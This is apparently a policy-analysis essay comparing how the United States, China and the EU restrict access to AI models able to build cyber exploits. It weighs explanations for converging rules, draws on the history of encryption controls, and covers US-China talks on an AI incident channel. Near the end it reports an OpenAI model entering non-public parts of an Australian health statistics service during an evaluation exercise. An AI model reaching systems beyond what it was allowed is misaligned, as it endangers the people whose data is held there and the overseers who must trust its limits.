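Holzinger and Knill call similar but separate responses to the same problem "independent problem-solving". Strictly, the term applies only when governments do not know about each other's choices, which is clearly not the case here. According to FDD, state-aligned Chinese security companies were calling for domestic "Mythos-class" models by July. Security pressure may still have made governments act.

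Similar restrictions may instead result from imitation. A government may study whether a foreign policy would work at home, or copy it simply to conform. Holzinger and Knill cite Bennett's observation that governments in a hurry are more likely to copy without much analysis. Similar restrictions may also result from rivalry, as each government responds to the other's controls with its own. Companies may also restrict access for their own reasons, such as to charge more for a scarce product, avoid blame for an attack or discourage regulation.

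These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security pressure | Soon after models become more dangerous | Varies, since each government starts from its own law | Anyone who might attack, including citizens |
| Imitation | After another country's rule | Repeats foreign numbers, terms and lists | The same as in the original, even where they fit badly |
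| Rivalry | Soon after the other side's controls | Stresses sovereignty and fair treatment | Foreigners, especially the rival's companies |
| Company interests | Around product launches, before any law | Leaves the company free to decide | Competitors and risky customers |

Timing best supports the security-pressure explanation in the United States, where the Trump administration changed course within weeks of Mythos Preview. Loesel called the review it was planning "arguably more intrusive" than the Biden requirement that Trump had condemned as radical. This quick reversal by an administration that dislikes regulation is good evidence that the danger influenced its policy. The EU set its date in the 2024 AI Act, long before any model could finish AISI's range, so that date is not evidence either way.

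In China the order of events fits several explanations. Reports that Beijing was considering export controls on models came less than four weeks after the June 12 order, and FDD described the idea as "mirroring" the American one. FDD also took it as a sign that Beijing was worried about its own companies' models. But the reports came before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the first Chinese model to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. That timing counts slightly against the view that officials were reacting to a domestic model.

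In January 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce objected to Biden's new licensing rule for chips and model weights, saying it obstructed normal trade and harmed innovation (Caixin, 2025). Twenty-one months later the ministry proposed licenses of its own. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said the draft could be seen as a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies (Associated Press, carried by PBS News).

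Retaliation does not explain the draft's targets well. A government that wanted to hurt American users could cut off their API access, which the draft does not restrict. On October 22, six days after the draft appeared, a social media account tied to China's state broadcaster repeated that foreigners could keep using Chinese models online. It also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministry seems more interested in keeping track of valuable technology. FDD adds that in July the ministry was considering tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, a practice that mainly threatens the developers' business.

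The strongest signs of imitation are in the wording. China's draft includes a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53. The match is only modest evidence of copying, because drafters like round powers of ten. If a drafter who had never seen the American rule were equally likely to choose 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷, the figures would match by chance one time in three, and the match would roughly triple the odds that the figure was copied. The draft also has a threshold of 2 trillion parameters, which has no counterpart in Biden's order.

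DeepSeek's risk policy is a clearer case of borrowing, since its list of risks matches the EU code's except for radiological and nuclear weapons. A company worried only about hackers would not have needed to include "harmful manipulation". But DeepSeek borrowed directly from the EU code, not through a Chinese rule, so governments' policies did not become more alike.

MiniMax's tier for selected institutions is weaker evidence, even though it came eight months after Project Glasswing. Any company with a useful but dangerous model might think of offering it first to people it trusts. Limiting the tier to domestic institutions also fits China's own rules on software flaws.

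Commercial motives help explain why companies in both countries chose who could use their models before a law required it. They explain DeepSeek's policy less well, because the policy makes open releases harder and DeepSeek won its users through open releases. The October registrations give some reason to suspect that officials quietly encouraged the restrictions, since both companies had dealt with the authorities about six weeks before announcing them in December. But there is no sign that anyone discussed hacking.

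### Whether hosting a developer matters more than regime type

The EU's position is hard to explain by danger alone. Its hospitals and power companies face the same attackers as American ones, and its officials followed Glasswing from the start, but EU law still has no procedure for selecting users. This suggests that having a domestic frontier developer may matter more than the type of government.

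| Place | Has a developer at or near the frontier | Government | Who selects users of offensive-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Democratic | Companies, with officials involved for some models |
| China | Yes, some months behind | Authoritarian | MiniMax for the full M4, with no known role for officials |
| EU | No | Democratic | Nobody under EU law, American companies in practice |

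The United States and the EU are both democratic but have made different choices, so regime type cannot be the whole explanation. Whether a state hosts a developer explains more, since the United States and China both host one and both have some selection of users. But this holds only if MiniMax's choice counts as selection. If only selection by a government counts, the United States is the one clear case, and hosting a developer no longer distinguishes it from China. Hosting the *leading* developer might explain the difference, but with only three cases, an explanation can always be adjusted to fit.

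Suppose someone lists twelve yes-or-no features that don't affect AI policy, such as whether each place has a written constitution or a large steel industry. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each place, it has a one in eight chance of matching the pattern "yes, yes, no", so an average of 1.5 of the twelve would match by luck.

Three cases are enough to refute the claim that security pressure leads all states to select who may use AI with offensive cyber capability. The EU does not select users, and its members have not begun to do so under their own national security powers. The cases cannot show why the EU does not, because it lacks both a frontier AI developer and a state's powers over national security, and either could be the reason.

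More cases would help. The three do not include an authoritarian country without a frontier developer. The United Arab Emirates could fill that gap, since its K2-Think model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Britain would also be a useful test, as a democracy that is home to Google DeepMind but not to its parent company. The release of a French model as strong as Mythos would be the most informative event. If the French government then began choosing who could use it, hosting a frontier developer would look much more important than it does now.

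### Encryption as a precedent

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1990s with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Banks and online shops needed it, criminals and foreign spies could use it, and copies of the software spread easily.

Until late 1996, American law treated most strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes, although people could use whatever encryption they liked within the United States. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a weaker one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found such a key in eight days by trying values on idle computers.

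In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to influence domestic use of encryption with the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of it in escrow. Police with legal authority could collect both halves and listen to the call. Buying the chip was voluntary. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the escrow. Only a 16-bit check protected the data that police needed, so a computer could produce a fake that passed after about 65,000 attempts.

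Few people bought the chip, and industry and civil liberties groups fought the escrow plans that followed. In January 2000 the government let companies export most strong consumer encryption after a single review. By then foreigners had plenty of substitutes. A George Washington University study had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

China and the United States had similar fears about encryption, yet China tightened its rules in October 1999 and the United States relaxed its own within a few months. The Chinese regulations treated commercial encryption technology as a state secret. Only approved companies could make or sell it, people could use only approved products, and foreigners needed permission. After foreign companies protested, officials explained in March 2000 that the rules covered only products whose core function was encryption, which exempted ordinary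 phones and browsers.

Chinese and American encryption rules later grew more alike. China's Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, lets people and companies use commercial encryption and exempts mass consumer products from import licenses and export controls. American rules are also looser for mass-market products. Trade is a more likely reason for this than security, since neither country could sell phones and software around the world if it controlled each one like a weapon.

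China and the United States continued to differ on the state's power over users at home. China's 2015 Counterterrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to help the police and security agencies decrypt data. Under a 1994 US law, phone companies do not have to decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves. When the FBI got a court order in 2016 to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, Apple fought the order in public until the FBI found another way in.

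The history of encryption controls suggests that AI rules may grow more alike where they interfere with trade, and that this may take decades. China's October draft treats open-source releases leniently and the American review leaves out open models, which already looks a little like the exceptions for consumer encryption. But governments may be able to keep restrictions on AI for longer, because only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas a programmer could write strong encryption from a published paper.

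### What specialists expect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford gives the best-known reason to expect lasting differences. *Digital Empires* (2023) describes an American model of regulation driven by the market, a Chinese one driven by the state and a European one based on rights. This fits the usual arrangements, in which American companies choose their customers, Chinese companies register with officials, and European law gives developers duties to protect the public. It fits emergencies less well, because the market played no part in the June 12 order. But Bradford's account covers everything from privacy to antitrust, so one exceptional order is weak evidence against it.

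Knill (2005), in *Introduction*, reports a theory by the political scientist Peter Hall that fits both the borrowing and the differences. Hall distinguished the ideas behind a policy, its instruments, and the settings of those instruments, such as the level of a threshold. Ideas are the hardest to change because people hold them deeply, while a government can adjust a setting without changing its important views. Knill notes that other researchers dispute this. In AI policy, a number and a list of risks seem to have spread easily between countries, while "core socialist values" and the American suspicion of licensing have not.

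Specialists on China disagree about where its policy is going. FDD's Jack Burnham thinks the government wants to spread open models around the world but fears what the strongest ones can do. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says Chinese developers are getting better at managing risks. If so, their practice may move closer to that of American companies. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics warns against reading too much into the October draft, since an export control usually isn't a ban (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)).

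Others expect rivalry to matter more than safety. China Money Network reports that the trade specialist Wendy Cutler warned after the October draft that the United States might soon retaliate. Retaliation would make the two countries' export rules more alike without making either safer from hackers. A Fudan University research center in Shanghai thinks the United States is moving toward "a global licensing system centered on Washington", in which other countries may need its approval to train their own frontier models. In an interview with Ma, the Beijing academic Liu Wei accuses critics of China's open models of using safety as a tool of competition. Each side tends to describe the other's controls as an attempt to dominate, even though it justifies its own on security grounds.

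Graylin and Rosenwasser recommend a kind of convergence rather than predicting one. They want the United States to regulate AI at home, as China and the EU do, and to keep its models open to the world. As evidence that China does not put winning the AI race above everything else, they note that Beijing discouraged its developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than domestic ones. But Beijing did this to create demand for Chinese chips, so it is weak evidence of caution about AI.

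### The talks on AI incidents

Talks between the United States and China could also make their restrictions more alike. Holzinger and Knill note that experts who work on a problem together often develop a common view of it, and that their governments may then adopt the same solution. The May summit led to plans for the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On September 20 Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips.

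The two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", while China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

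EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither the United States nor China had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article also describes how, in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns of this kind of mistake and points to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model.

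An alert system between the United States and China could make their domestic rules more alike even if nobody intends it to. A government can warn another only about incidents it knows about, so both would need companies to report them quickly. Providers of the most capable models already have that duty in the EU, and large frontier developers have one under California law, but no federal law imposes it on American developers in general. The two governments also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). If the exchange goes well, Chinese officials might begin to test for hacking ability, which registration largely does not cover now.

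Distrust could easily prevent this. A useful test of hacking ability shows what a country's best models can attack, and neither government will want to reveal that to the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room to cooperate on cybersecurity despite American accusations that Chinese companies have stolen AI technology.

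The talks are more likely to produce similar testing and reporting than similar rules about users. Bessent's agenda for the November meeting included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but neither topic determines whether a penetration tester in Hangzhou or Boston may use a system after its release.
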